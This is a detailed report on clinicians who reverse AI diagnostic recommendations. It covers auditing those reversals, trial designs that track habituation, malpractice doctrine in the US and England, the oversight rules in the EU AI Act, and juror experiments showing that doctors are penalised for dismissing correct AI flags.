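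Clinicians will also learn which reasons the hospital approves of, so it should prefer reasons that someone can check. In the Vanderbilt trial, for example, researchers recorded why each team refused the advice, and a hospital could easily find out whether a child who was "about to go home" did go home the next day. A patient's preference needs different treatment, because if a patient understands the risk and declines a biopsy, a later cancer does not make the decision wrong.

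Reviewers still have no biopsy result for patients whose clinician decided against one. The hospital could offer a random sample of these patients an early follow-up scan, or search cancer registries for all of them a few years later. It could also randomly decide whether a reversal stands, if the patient consents and the evidence leaves real doubt about which choice is better. This would test reversals most directly, but few clinicians will want to leave a case to chance when they believe the model is wrong.

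The audit can also improve the model's advice. Alibaba identified the orders for which its warehouse workers were more likely than not to reject the recommended box, and changed the recommendation in advance. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, this reduced rejections by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. In a hospital, this would make sense only for reversals that the audit had found to be correct, because otherwise the model would repeat the clinicians' mistakes.

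### How clinicians change with use

An audit from a model's first month may not describe its second year, because clinicians might learn where the model fails, start to accept everything it suggests, or grow so tired of its alerts that they ignore them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 took account of such changes in behaviour.

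One recommendation is that trials estimate four separate effects. Suppose that after six months, clinicians who have never used a model are right in 80% of cases, those who first see it that month in 86%, and those who have used it throughout in 83%. Clinicians who used it for six months and have just lost it are right in 78%.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use, against never | +6 points |
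| Habituation | Use throughout, against first use | −3 points |
| Global | Use throughout, against never | +3 points |
| Skilling | Use followed by removal, against never | −2 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A trial that measured only the global effect would report a gain of three points and miss that half of the initial benefit had disappeared. The hospital might recover some of the lost benefit if it found out whether clinicians had begun to trust the model too much or to ignore it.

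Many trials randomly decide, case by case, whether the clinician sees the model's advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the result if earlier cases affect later ones. In the example, clinicians who see the advice in half of their cases might change only half as much. They would then be right in 84.5% of cases with the advice and 79% without it, an apparent gain of 5.5 points, while the gain from using the model in every case is only three points.

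Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomizes clinicians rather than cases. Some clinicians have the model throughout, some never have it, some gain it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. A trial with five periods needs at least ten clinicians to fill every group, and in practice many more. Because the design splits clinicians into so many groups, it measures the global effect less precisely than a trial that gives the model to half of them. Wang and Baiocchi accept that the simpler design may be better when few clinicians are available.

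Their design assumes that the model stays the same until the trial ends, which is hard to guarantee when the developer updates the software every few months. It also tests whether giving clinicians a model helps, not whether they should be free to reverse it. A hospital could get closer to answering that second question by recording the model's recommendations even when clinicians could not see them, as the design allows. In cases where the correct answer later becomes known, the hospital could compare every group with the model alone, and check whether clinicians who had used the model for a year were better at judging when to reverse it than those who had just started.

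## What malpractice law asks when clinician and model disagree

A clinician who overrules a model's recommendation takes a legal risk as well as a medical one, because the patient may sue if the model was right. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, while rejecting it means justifying the decision in the record and perhaps leaving a cancer untreated.

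Suppose the specialist rejects the flag. She writes in the notes that the nodule is smooth and full of fluid, with no solid part, so she sees no reason for a biopsy. Eighteen months later, the patient turns out to have thyroid cancer. Being wrong is not enough to make the specialist liable, even though the model was right and the record proves that she saw its warning.

### What the patient has to prove

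Most malpractice claims are negligence claims, in which the patient must prove that each of four things is more likely than not: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, as anyone treating a patient does; the doctor breached that duty by giving care below the legal standard; the breach caused the patient's harm; and the harm is of a kind the law compensates, such as an injury.

A wrong diagnosis is not in itself a breach. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English law holds people liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, and a reasonable choice can turn out badly. The same is true in American law. If an unreasonable choice turns out well, nobody has a claim.

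Courts therefore hear about only some reversals. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, clinicians made 60 well-chosen reversals, of which 40 corrected the model and 20 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Only the 20 patients harmed by a reversal might have grounds to sue over it. The effect of all 60 reversals on the number of lawsuits depends on whether clinicians can be held liable for following a model's bad advice. If they can't, the reversals create up to 20 claims and prevent none, but if they can, the reversals also prevent up to 40.

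Causation can defeat a claim even when the doctor was careless. Suppose cancer returns in 10 of 100 patients who have prompt treatment and in 15 of 100 who have it 18 months late. Ten of those 15 would have had a recurrence anyway, so the delay accounts for only a third of them:

*chance that the delay caused the harm = (risk with delay − risk without delay) ÷ risk with delay*

The result exceeds one half only if the delay more than doubles the risk. Berz notes that an English court considered a "doubling of the risk" test in litigation over oral contraceptives, but that judges remain reluctant to decide causation by statistics. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor dismissed a lump under a patient's arm as harmless, and the delay cut the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The patient lost in the House of Lords because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. Some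 American states would compensate him for the lost chance itself.

### Custom and reasonable care in the United States

American courts usually expect a business to take reasonable care even if the rest of its trade does not. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather reports. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time.

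Courts traditionally treated doctors more leniently and judged them by the customs of their own profession. Berz points out that judging doctors by custom makes verdicts more predictable and limits the influence of a judge's biases. It also discourages improvement, because doctors are safe from liability if they keep to the old method but risk it if they try a better one and a patient is harmed.

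A famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors liable for not testing a young woman for glaucoma. The doctors had followed the custom of not testing patients under 40, in whom the disease is very rare, but the test was cheap and harmless. Few courts have gone that far, though courts in many states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do and treat custom as evidence of that.

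The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, publishes "restatements" of judge-made law that courts often follow but do not have to. In May 2024 it approved its first restatement on medical malpractice, which moves away from strict reliance on customary practice. The restatement defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances, and a jury may find that a common practice falls short of that standard. The change takes effect only where a state's courts adopt it, and some states have set the standard by statute.

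Under a rule based on custom, the thyroid specialist has a good defence if most specialists would have left such a nodule alone, whatever their software displayed. Under a rule based on reasonable care, the patient's lawyers could also argue that a competent specialist would have heeded a warning from a well-tested tool, even if few specialists use one yet. They would still need an expert witness to support this argument.

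### Bolam and Bolitho in England

English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient was seriously injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. He lost because a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

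*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added the requirement that this opinion have a logical basis. If experts defend a practice, a judge can ask whether they have weighed its risks against its benefits. Doctors rarely lose on this ground, but one did in *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), after leaving a man at home who was still unwell days after a head injury. The risk of a bleed was small, but the possible consequences were so grave that the court found no logical defence for not sending him to hospital.

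This weighing of risks resembles the calculation behind a good reversal. Learned Hand put it as a formula in 1947, under which someone is negligent for omitting a precaution if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the harm. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a biopsy, the specialist should order the biopsy when the chance of cancer exceeds 10%. Berz stresses that the formula is no part of English law, but she thinks it makes explicit what English judges do more loosely.

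*P* is hard to estimate. Even if tests show that 30% of flagged nodules are cancers, the share could be much lower among those that look like plain cysts to a specialist, as with the almost clear scans in the first section. An expert defending the specialist would have to explain why this nodule seemed safer than most flagged ones, and a judge may or may not accept "it looked like a cyst" as an explanation.

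### Why the law may favour ordinary care

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) analyzed how existing American law applies to a doctor who receives a model's advice. They distinguished advice that matches standard care from advice that departs from it.

| Model recommends | Clinician's response | Patient receives | If the patient is harmed |
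|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepts | Standard care | Probably not liable |
| Standard care | Rejects | Nonstandard care | Probably liable |
| Nonstandard care | Accepts | Nonstandard care | Probably liable |
| Nonstandard care | Rejects | Standard care | Probably not liable |

If the patient is unharmed, the doctor is not liable in any of these cases. If the patient is harmed, liability depends only on whether the care was standard, not on whether the doctor agreed with the model or whether the model was right. The safest course is therefore to give standard care every time and use the model only to confirm it, according to Radiology Business's summary of the article.

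That safety can do patients serious harm. A model might recommend an unusually high dose of a drug for 100 patients, when the high dose is right for 70 of them and the usual dose is right for 30. If the doctor follows the model, 30 patients receive the wrong dose, and any who are harmed have a good claim. If she gives everyone the usual dose, 70 patients receive the wrong dose, but none has a good claim. A doctor who worries mainly about lawsuits will give everyone the usual dose.

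According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected the law to change slowly. Because tort law is conservative, they thought courts would accept a model's advice as a defence for nonstandard care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting such advice. Seven years later, Sánchez describes a similar in-between state, in which doctors do not yet customarily use AI and are not yet negligent for failing to use it. Jurors may be ahead of legal doctrine, since *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* found that lay people also consider whether the doctor followed the AI.

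The scheme works best when everyone agrees on what standard care is, as with a drug dose. In the thyroid case, standard care is to leave a simple cyst alone and to biopsy a suspicious nodule. The doctor and the model disagree about which one the patient has, so her reversal is standard care only if the nodule looked like a cyst. Expert witnesses would have to look at the old images and say what a competent specialist should have seen, much as they would if no model had been involved.

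Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that defends doctors against claims, has called for law reform. Mondaq's *doctors bots and the buck* quotes its warning that clinicians "could be left in a bind", accused of negligence if they reject a model's good recommendation and blamed for the result if they follow a bad one.

### The prediction that law will require the machine

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted nearly the opposite in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), published the same year as Price and colleagues' paper. They argue that once machines are demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require hospitals to use them. A hospital that relied on doctors instead would face a claim whenever one of them missed something the machine would have caught. Hospitals have often had a good excuse to put off adopting new equipment because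 of its high price, but software costs little to run on each additional patient.

Doctors would then have strong reason to defer to the model. Froomkin and colleagues write that a physician who overrules a machine with a much better record takes "a terrible malpractice risk". They concede that the physician may also be unhelpful to patients, because she will sometimes overrule the machine's correct diagnosis.

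They object mainly to the long-term effects of this deference. If models make nearly all the diagnoses in a specialty, fewer doctors will train in it, and the records used to train the next model will consist mostly of the previous model's answers. Suppose a model mistakes a rare disease for a common one in 100 patients and every doctor accepts the answer. The records then contain 100 false cases of the common disease, and a model trained on them will learn the same mistake. If doctors had diagnosed some of those patients independently, a few records would have pointed to the error. The problem gets worse if the model also chooses the treatment, because patients with the same symptoms will all receive the same drug and nobody will learn whether another would have worked better.

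Froomkin and colleagues consider taxing the software, exempting it from malpractice law, and reviving the old rule of judging doctors by the practice of their own locality. They settle on changing the standard of care to require a doctor's meaningful participation in diagnosis. They admit this will be expensive, since someone must pay for both the machine and the doctor.

A doctor who must take part but faces a lawsuit after every mistaken reversal will probably approve whatever the model recommends. Their rule would therefore need a second rule that protects reasonable reversals, and they accept that the law must balance the value of human judgment against each patient's interest in the best result. In the earlier example with overlapping errors, reversals lowered the number of right answers from 900 to 897, so current patients would get slightly worse results in order to protect future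 patients. A hospital could also get independent diagnoses without giving doctors the final decision, by having them read a sample of cases without seeing the model's answer.

In the thyroid case, this prediction counts against the specialist if the tool is demonstrably better than specialists at judging nodules. Her careful note would prove that she knew the tool's result and overruled it. But few of the models discussed so far have outperformed clinicians on real patients, and the Epic sepsis model did much worse outside its developer's own tests. The prediction does not apply until a model has been shown to outperform clinicians at hospitals like hers.

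### Why better statistics may not create a duty

Berz concludes that doctors have no general duty under current English law to follow a model's recommendation. She rejects the argument that a model's superior accuracy creates such a duty. Her analysis covers models that analyse images or patient data and excludes generative AI.

One of Berz's reasons is that doctors can seldom tell how often a model will be wrong for their own patients. Doctors who prescribe a drug may not know the details of its trials, but they can rely on the regulator's standards for safety and effectiveness. Berz thinks the marks that allow AI devices onto the British and European markets offer much weaker assurance. A model that performs well on average can also perform worse for some groups of patients.

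Another of Berz's reasons is that a model that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor. In the radiology experiment, 22% of the radiologists did at least as well as the model, which supports her factual claim. But her legal argument fits poorly with the objective standard she describes, under which a court compares a doctor with a reasonably competent member of the same specialty and does not excuse the doctor for being worse than that. The argument therefore protects unusually good specialists more than weak ones, who are most likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

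Berz also argues that negligence law concerns the particular patient, not averages. That is true, but medical guidelines rest on averages too, and her argument is much stronger when the doctor has contextual information.

Berz argues that a duty to follow a model can arise only if several conditions all hold. The hospital must be using the model lawfully and for the kind of patient it was built for. The model must have the endorsement of a respected body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the English health service. Doctors must have had clear information about the model's data and limits before adopting it, and they must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it made its recommendation.

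Even then, a doctor may depart from the recommendation if she can explain why. English judges already treat following a guideline as good evidence of reasonable care and expect an explanation for departing from one. Berz would accept the explanation that the patient falls outside the model's intended use, or that its training data are biased in a way that matters to the case, but not "mere unease". If most specialists come to rely on a tool, professional custom could eventually replace formal endorsement.

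The most doubtful condition is that a doctor must understand the recommendation. Berz suggests displays that highlight the part of an image that most influenced the model, or list the facts that raised its estimate. Sánchez warns that such explanations are approximations produced after the model has answered, that small changes in the input can alter them, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. A legal duty should not depend on whether a hospital bought software with a convincing display. If a large trial had shown that patients do better when doctors follow a model, it is hard to see why doctors should be freer to ignore it than to ignore an effective drug whose mechanism nobody understands.

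If NICE has not endorsed the thyroid tool, the specialist keeps her discretion, and a reasoned note should protect her. If NICE has endorsed it and the other conditions hold, she needs more justification. Her note gives a clinical reason and shows that she considered the nodule herself, but the reason is only a different reading of the same image. Her defence would be stronger if the note mentioned something the tool had not taken into account. A court could reasonably decide either way.

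### Records and consent

The specialist is still better off having written the note. A doctor who departs from a protocol without explanation risks the court inferring that she had no good reason. Berz describes a line of English cases in which missing evidence counted against the party who should have kept it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court declined to draw the inference the patient wanted from a missing call log, which the defendant had no duty to keep.

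Berz would apply the same principle to AI. A hospital that deletes a model's output, or never records how a doctor responded to it, should not benefit from the missing record. Careful records therefore help honest doctors, but they also help patients' lawyers, who can use them to show the court a dated warning of a missed cancer. Patients seldom had such evidence before hospitals used this software.

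The specialist could also have told the patient about the disagreement. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British doctors have had to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. The law is unsettled on whether a rejected AI warning counts as such a risk. If the patient had heard that the software flagged a possible cancer, that the specialist disagreed and that a biopsy was available, and had then declined the biopsy, the later claim would be much weaker. Patients can say how much they would mind a needle in the neck compared with a small chance of missing a cancer, even if, as Berz worries, they cannot judge between a doctor and a machine.

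### Rules that assume a person can reverse the model

Other rules are written on the assumption that a clinician will review a model's output. Drabiak (2022) explains in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* that state medical practice acts in the United States define who may diagnose and treat patients. A hospital that let a model decide alone would have to address those laws before any question of negligence.

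In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, adopted guidance on AI. It makes the physician responsible for responding appropriately to a model's recommendation. Doctors should be able to give a reason for following a recommendation and should record why they depart from one, as the thyroid specialist did. The guidance is advisory, and each state board decides whether to apply it.

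Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes further, because it will bind the companies that make high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can reverse its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A hospital that forbade every reversal would struggle to comply. But the Act would not settle the thyroid case, because it does not specify when a reversal is reasonable.

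These duties do not apply yet. Sánchez reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI built into most medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The delay also applies to a duty Berz relies on, which requires hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Even once that duty applies, six months may be too short for a cancer discovered after 18 months.

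The European Union has also dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for patients to prove that an AI system harmed them (Iong, 2026). The same paper, *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, reports that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only advises. Patients in Europe therefore depend mainly on national negligence law and on product liability claims against manufacturers.

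The American rule § 92.210 forbids discrimination through decision-support tools and requires providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of it. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, still treat the rule as binding in a version dated August 2026. They model its effect on a physician who faces liability for following a wrong recommendation from a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group.

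For example, a doctor might choose the right treatment for 70 of 100 such patients on her own and for 85 by following the tool. Following it helps 15 more patients but exposes her to liability for the 15 it gets wrong. If she minds each of those liabilities as much as she minds one patient receiving the wrong treatment, the liability cancels out the benefit and she may stop consulting the tool. Luan and colleagues find that moderate liability can reduce the use of AI for the very patients the rule protects, while heavier liability can restore it by pushing the developer to make the tool more accurate for them. They derived this result mathematically rather than by observing doctors.

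### Actual claims and complaints

Courts have decided very little about this. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, says in guidance updated in September 2026 that *Bolam* and *Bolitho* still govern such claims, but that courts have not yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI. None of the judgments that Berz relies on concerns a doctor who overruled a model.

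Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have contributed to the patient's harm. These claims are still far from a ruling, and they could just as easily involve a doctor who trusted a bad recommendation as one who rejected a good one.

NHS Resolution seems to expect disputes mainly over clinicians who wrongly relied on AI. Its guidance lists likely areas of dispute: whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to use their own judgment, whether they used it as approved, and whether they disregarded its known limitations. NHS Resolution also tells clinicians to check AI results before acting on them. Nothing on the list directly concerns a clinician who checked a correct result and wrongly rejected it.

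Professional regulators have received a few complaints alleging that clinicians used AI inappropriately. According to HSJ, a trade journal for the English health service, the General Medical Council (GMC) received eight complaints about eight doctors in 2025 and six about five doctors in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints without an investigation. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026. A regulator's decision on such a complaint would not settle what negligence law requires.

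American case law on medical AI is also thin. MedTech Dive reported in 2019 that Price and colleagues had found little of it. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), by Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, draws largely on disputes about other kinds of software because so few decisions concerned AI.

Fear of a lawsuit may still change what doctors do, but how much a lawsuit should worry them depends on who pays the damages. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims over AI used in treating NHS patients, even if an employee used a tool that the hospital had not approved. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the hospital far more often than the software's developer. An English hospital doctor who wrongly overrules a model is therefore unlikely to pay damages herself, though she may have to answer to her employer and her regulator. Many American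 doctors are sued by name and buy their own insurance, so the incentives that Price and colleagues describe are probably stronger in the United States.

Court judgments may remain scarce for some years. A missed cancer can take years to appear, and the patient may never learn that software had flagged it. If the patient does learn of it and sues, the hospital may settle, and a settlement sets no precedent.

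## How jurors and medical experts judge a reversal

Doctors can use a new technology for years before a patient sues over it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years, and the first over MRI after four. Researchers have therefore written hypothetical malpractice cases and asked people to judge the doctor. The answers only partly match Price and colleagues' prediction that standard care would protect doctors whatever the model had recommended.

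### A chemotherapy dose

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each participant read a case, based on an example from Price and colleagues, about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

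Because every patient came to harm, the experiment compares how people react to doctors who accepted wrong advice from the model with how they react to doctors who rejected correct advice.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave the same case to new American participants, German adults and German physicians. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert in malpractice cases, and that expert's opinion often decides the outcome, so the physicians, who came from four university hospitals, answered as if they were the expert.

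| Average rating | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| *Advantage of accepting the advice* | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
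| *Advantage of giving standard care* | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, but its comparisons between groups imply a figure of about 6.07.)

The last two rows average the ratings to separate the effect of accepting the advice from that of giving standard care. If legal doctrine alone had guided the participants, only standard care would have mattered. In 2020, accepting the model's advice mattered nearly twice as much as giving standard care. Participants judged a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the model's advice more favorably than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose.

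By 2023, the gap in ratings between doctors who accepted standard advice and those who rejected it had shrunk from 1.90 points to 0.71, mostly because ratings rose for those who rejected it. Americans may have become more willing to let a doctor disagree with AI, but the two studies also recruited and screened their participants differently. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of theirs for failing questions about the case, and the later study excluded nearly half of its Americans, whereas real juries include inattentive people. The later study appeared in September 2026, but its data are from 2023 and 2024, so opinion may have changed since.

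The German physicians were more lenient overall, rating the decisions about 0.7 points higher than the Americans did. They also rated a doctor who accepted the fivefold dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. They gave standard care a small advantage, but with only 248 physicians in the analysis, that could be due to chance. German adults were the only group to give more weight to standard care than to the model's advice.

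Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judge accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equally reasonable. Their test is lenient, because it was designed to rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more. Among the Americans, ratings for accepting and rejecting *standard* advice differed by about 0.44 standard deviations, which the researchers treat as an important gap. A difference too small for their test to rule out could therefore still matter to a doctor deciding whether to reject nonstandard advice.

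These ratings also can't be read as verdicts, because nearly all the averages are above the midpoint of the scale and nobody knows how low a rating has to be before a juror would find against the doctor.

### A missed bleed

In experiments on radiology, researchers have asked people directly for a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes one such experiment, led by Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 adults judged two imaginary radiologists. One had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and the other had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

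| What participants learned about the missed bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses bleeds | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Judgments against the radiologist were nearly 20 percentage points more common when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct model than when no AI was used. They were only about six points less common when the radiologist had agreed with an incorrect model, and that difference could be due to chance.

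The penalty makes sense given how jurors see a missed abnormality. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it for themselves. They then find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. This hindsight bias also affects cases without AI, but if a model flagged the bleed at the time, the radiologist can't argue that it is obvious only in hindsight.

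Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learned the model's error rate. For the radiologist who had agreed with the model, this was the false omission rate, the share of the model's "no bleed" answers that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume AI is "magic and gets everything perfect". He says learning about its errors also makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. Another possible explanation for the drop from 50% to 33% is that a radiologist has good reason to trust a model's "no bleed" answer if such answers are rarely wrong.

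### Reading the scan twice

A later experiment by the same group varied how the radiologist worked while keeping the model's flag and the radiologist's mistake the same. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old whose brain bleed the AI correctly flagged on a scan. The radiologist missed the bleed, the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, and irreversible brain damage resulted.

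When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had read it twice, first without the AI and then with it, 74 of 140 (53%) found this. The true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. *Nature Health* published the study in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

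The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who used no AI, so a second reading may remove most of the penalty for dismissing a correct flag. Participants may have seen the extra reading as a sign of care or given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who read the scan twice also formed an independent opinion.

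Reading twice takes the radiologist longer and may not help the patient, since answering first did not raise doctors' scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues. A hospital could therefore adopt this procedure and lose fewer lawsuits without making more accurate diagnoses.

### How a real trial would differ

Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, see the scan and talk to each other before they decide. The doctor's expert could reduce the penalty for a reversal by explaining the model's weaknesses, and the patient's expert could increase it by praising the model.

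Discussion could turn a modest difference in how individual jurors lean into a much larger difference in verdicts. Suppose 12 jurors form their opinions independently and the jury then adopts the view most of them held at the start. If each juror has a 75% chance of siding with the patient, at least seven of the 12 will do so 95% of the time. If each has a 53% chance, at least seven will do so only 47% of the time. The 22-point gap between individuals would become a 48-point gap between juries. Real juries don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows why the percentages in these experiments shouldn't be read as a doctor's chance of losing a case.

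The experiments cover only one drug and two missed findings, and the patient is harmed in every case, so participants never judge a doctor who was right to reverse the model. This is realistic, because a patient whose doctor was right has no reason to sue. But it means the experiments measure the penalty for a wrong reversal, not the overall legal risk of reversing, which also depends on how often a doctor's reversals are right.

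### How the penalty changes decisions

Suppose a doctor has to make a yes/no decision, every harmed patient sues, and the two possible mistakes do equal harm. After wrongly reversing the model, she has a 70% chance of being found liable. After wrongly following it, she has a 50% chance. These rates are assumptions, though they are close to the results of the bleed experiment. If *q* is the chance that the model is wrong, her chance of liability is:

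*if she reverses: 0.70 × (1 − q)*

*if she follows: 0.50 × q*

Reversing carries less risk only when *q* is above 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.50), or about 58%. To make as many correct decisions as possible, she should reverse whenever *q* is above 50%.

If a clinician reverses the model in 100 cases where it has a 55% chance of being wrong, she can expect to correct 55 mistakes and spoil 45 right answers, for a net gain of ten. Her patients do better overall, but she can expect to be found liable 31.5 times (70% of the 45 wrong reversals), compared with 27.5 times if she follows the model (50% of its 55 mistakes).

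Few doctors care only about lawsuits. A doctor who minds being found liable exactly as much as making a wrong decision needs to be about 53% sure that the model is wrong before she overrules it. With the figures from the radiology experiments, a radiologist who thinks only of liability needs to be 60% sure if she reads the scan once and 51% sure if she reads it twice. The 51% figure assumes that jurors still find against her half the time when she and the model both miss the bleed.

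Telling jurors about the model's errors could raise the threshold, even though it helps the doctor in court. If this information lowers the liability rate for wrongly following the model from 50% to 33%, the rate for wrongly reversing it has to fall from 75% to 50% to keep the threshold at 60%. If that rate falls by less, the threshold rises and doctors have even more reason to follow the model.

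### Which reversals the penalty prevents

Whether patients benefit from a 58% threshold depends on how well doctors estimate the chance that the model is wrong. A doctor who puts that chance at 54% would reverse the model if she cared only about accuracy, but fear of liability leads her to follow it.

| Her estimate of 54% is | True chance that the model is wrong | Right answers per 100 if she reverses | Right answers per 100 if she follows | Effect of the penalty |
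|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 54% | 54 | 46 | −8 |
| 15 points too high | 39% | 39 | 61 | +22 |
| 15 points too low | 69% | 69 | 31 | −38 |

The penalty prevents bad reversals by doctors who are too quick to think the model is wrong, but it also prevents good ones by doctors who judge the model accurately or already trust it too much. In a hospital with both kinds of doctor, the gain and the loss could cancel out, leaving average results unchanged.

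The penalty also has little effect on the most confident reversals. A doctor who knows about a broken leg that the model doesn't take into account may be 95% sure that the model is wrong, so she will reverse it under either threshold. The penalty is more likely to stop her from reversing the model on a vague impression that the patient looks unwell. Meehl would probably have approved, but some vague impressions are right. The penalty will not deter a doctor whose 95% confidence is unjustified, either.

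### Flags that nobody dares dismiss

Wrongly dismissing a model's flag usually does more harm than wrongly accepting one. Patients seldom sue over an unnecessary test, so fear of liability mostly discourages doctors from dismissing flags.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe this mathematically. In their model, a person chooses between a safe option, such as ordering a test, and a risky one, such as not ordering it. A mistake feels worse if the person made it against an algorithm's advice, either because others will blame them or because they measure losses against what the algorithm recommended. When the algorithm recommends the safe option, the person takes the risky one only if the chance of a bad outcome is no more than

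*F ÷ (F + M + D)*

where *F* is the harm from a false alarm, *M* is the harm from a miss, and *D* is the extra cost to the decision maker of a miss that goes against the advice.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist who cares only about patients should dismiss a flag when the chance of a bleed is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the prospect of a lawsuit makes a miss twice as bad for her, she dismisses it only below 1/21, or about 5%. Among 1,000 flagged patients who each have a 7% chance of a bleed given everything she knows, dismissing the flags causes 70 misses, which are as bad as 700 false alarms, while following them causes 930 false alarms. Fear of a lawsuit leads her to follow the flags, which leaves the patients worse off by the equivalent of 230 false alarms.

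In the Moscow data, following all the flags that radiologists dismissed would have been worthwhile only if a miss was more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. Radiologists who fear lawsuits enough could act as if a miss were that bad, which would harm the patients with false alarms. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the *Nature Health* study, similarly told Penn State that when radiologists face too great a penalty for disagreeing with AI, patients go through anxiety and further tests, and healthcare costs rise for everyone.

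A doctor who fears lawsuits in this way can make worse decisions after seeing a model's output, even if she weighs the evidence correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none, because people stop acting on what they know.

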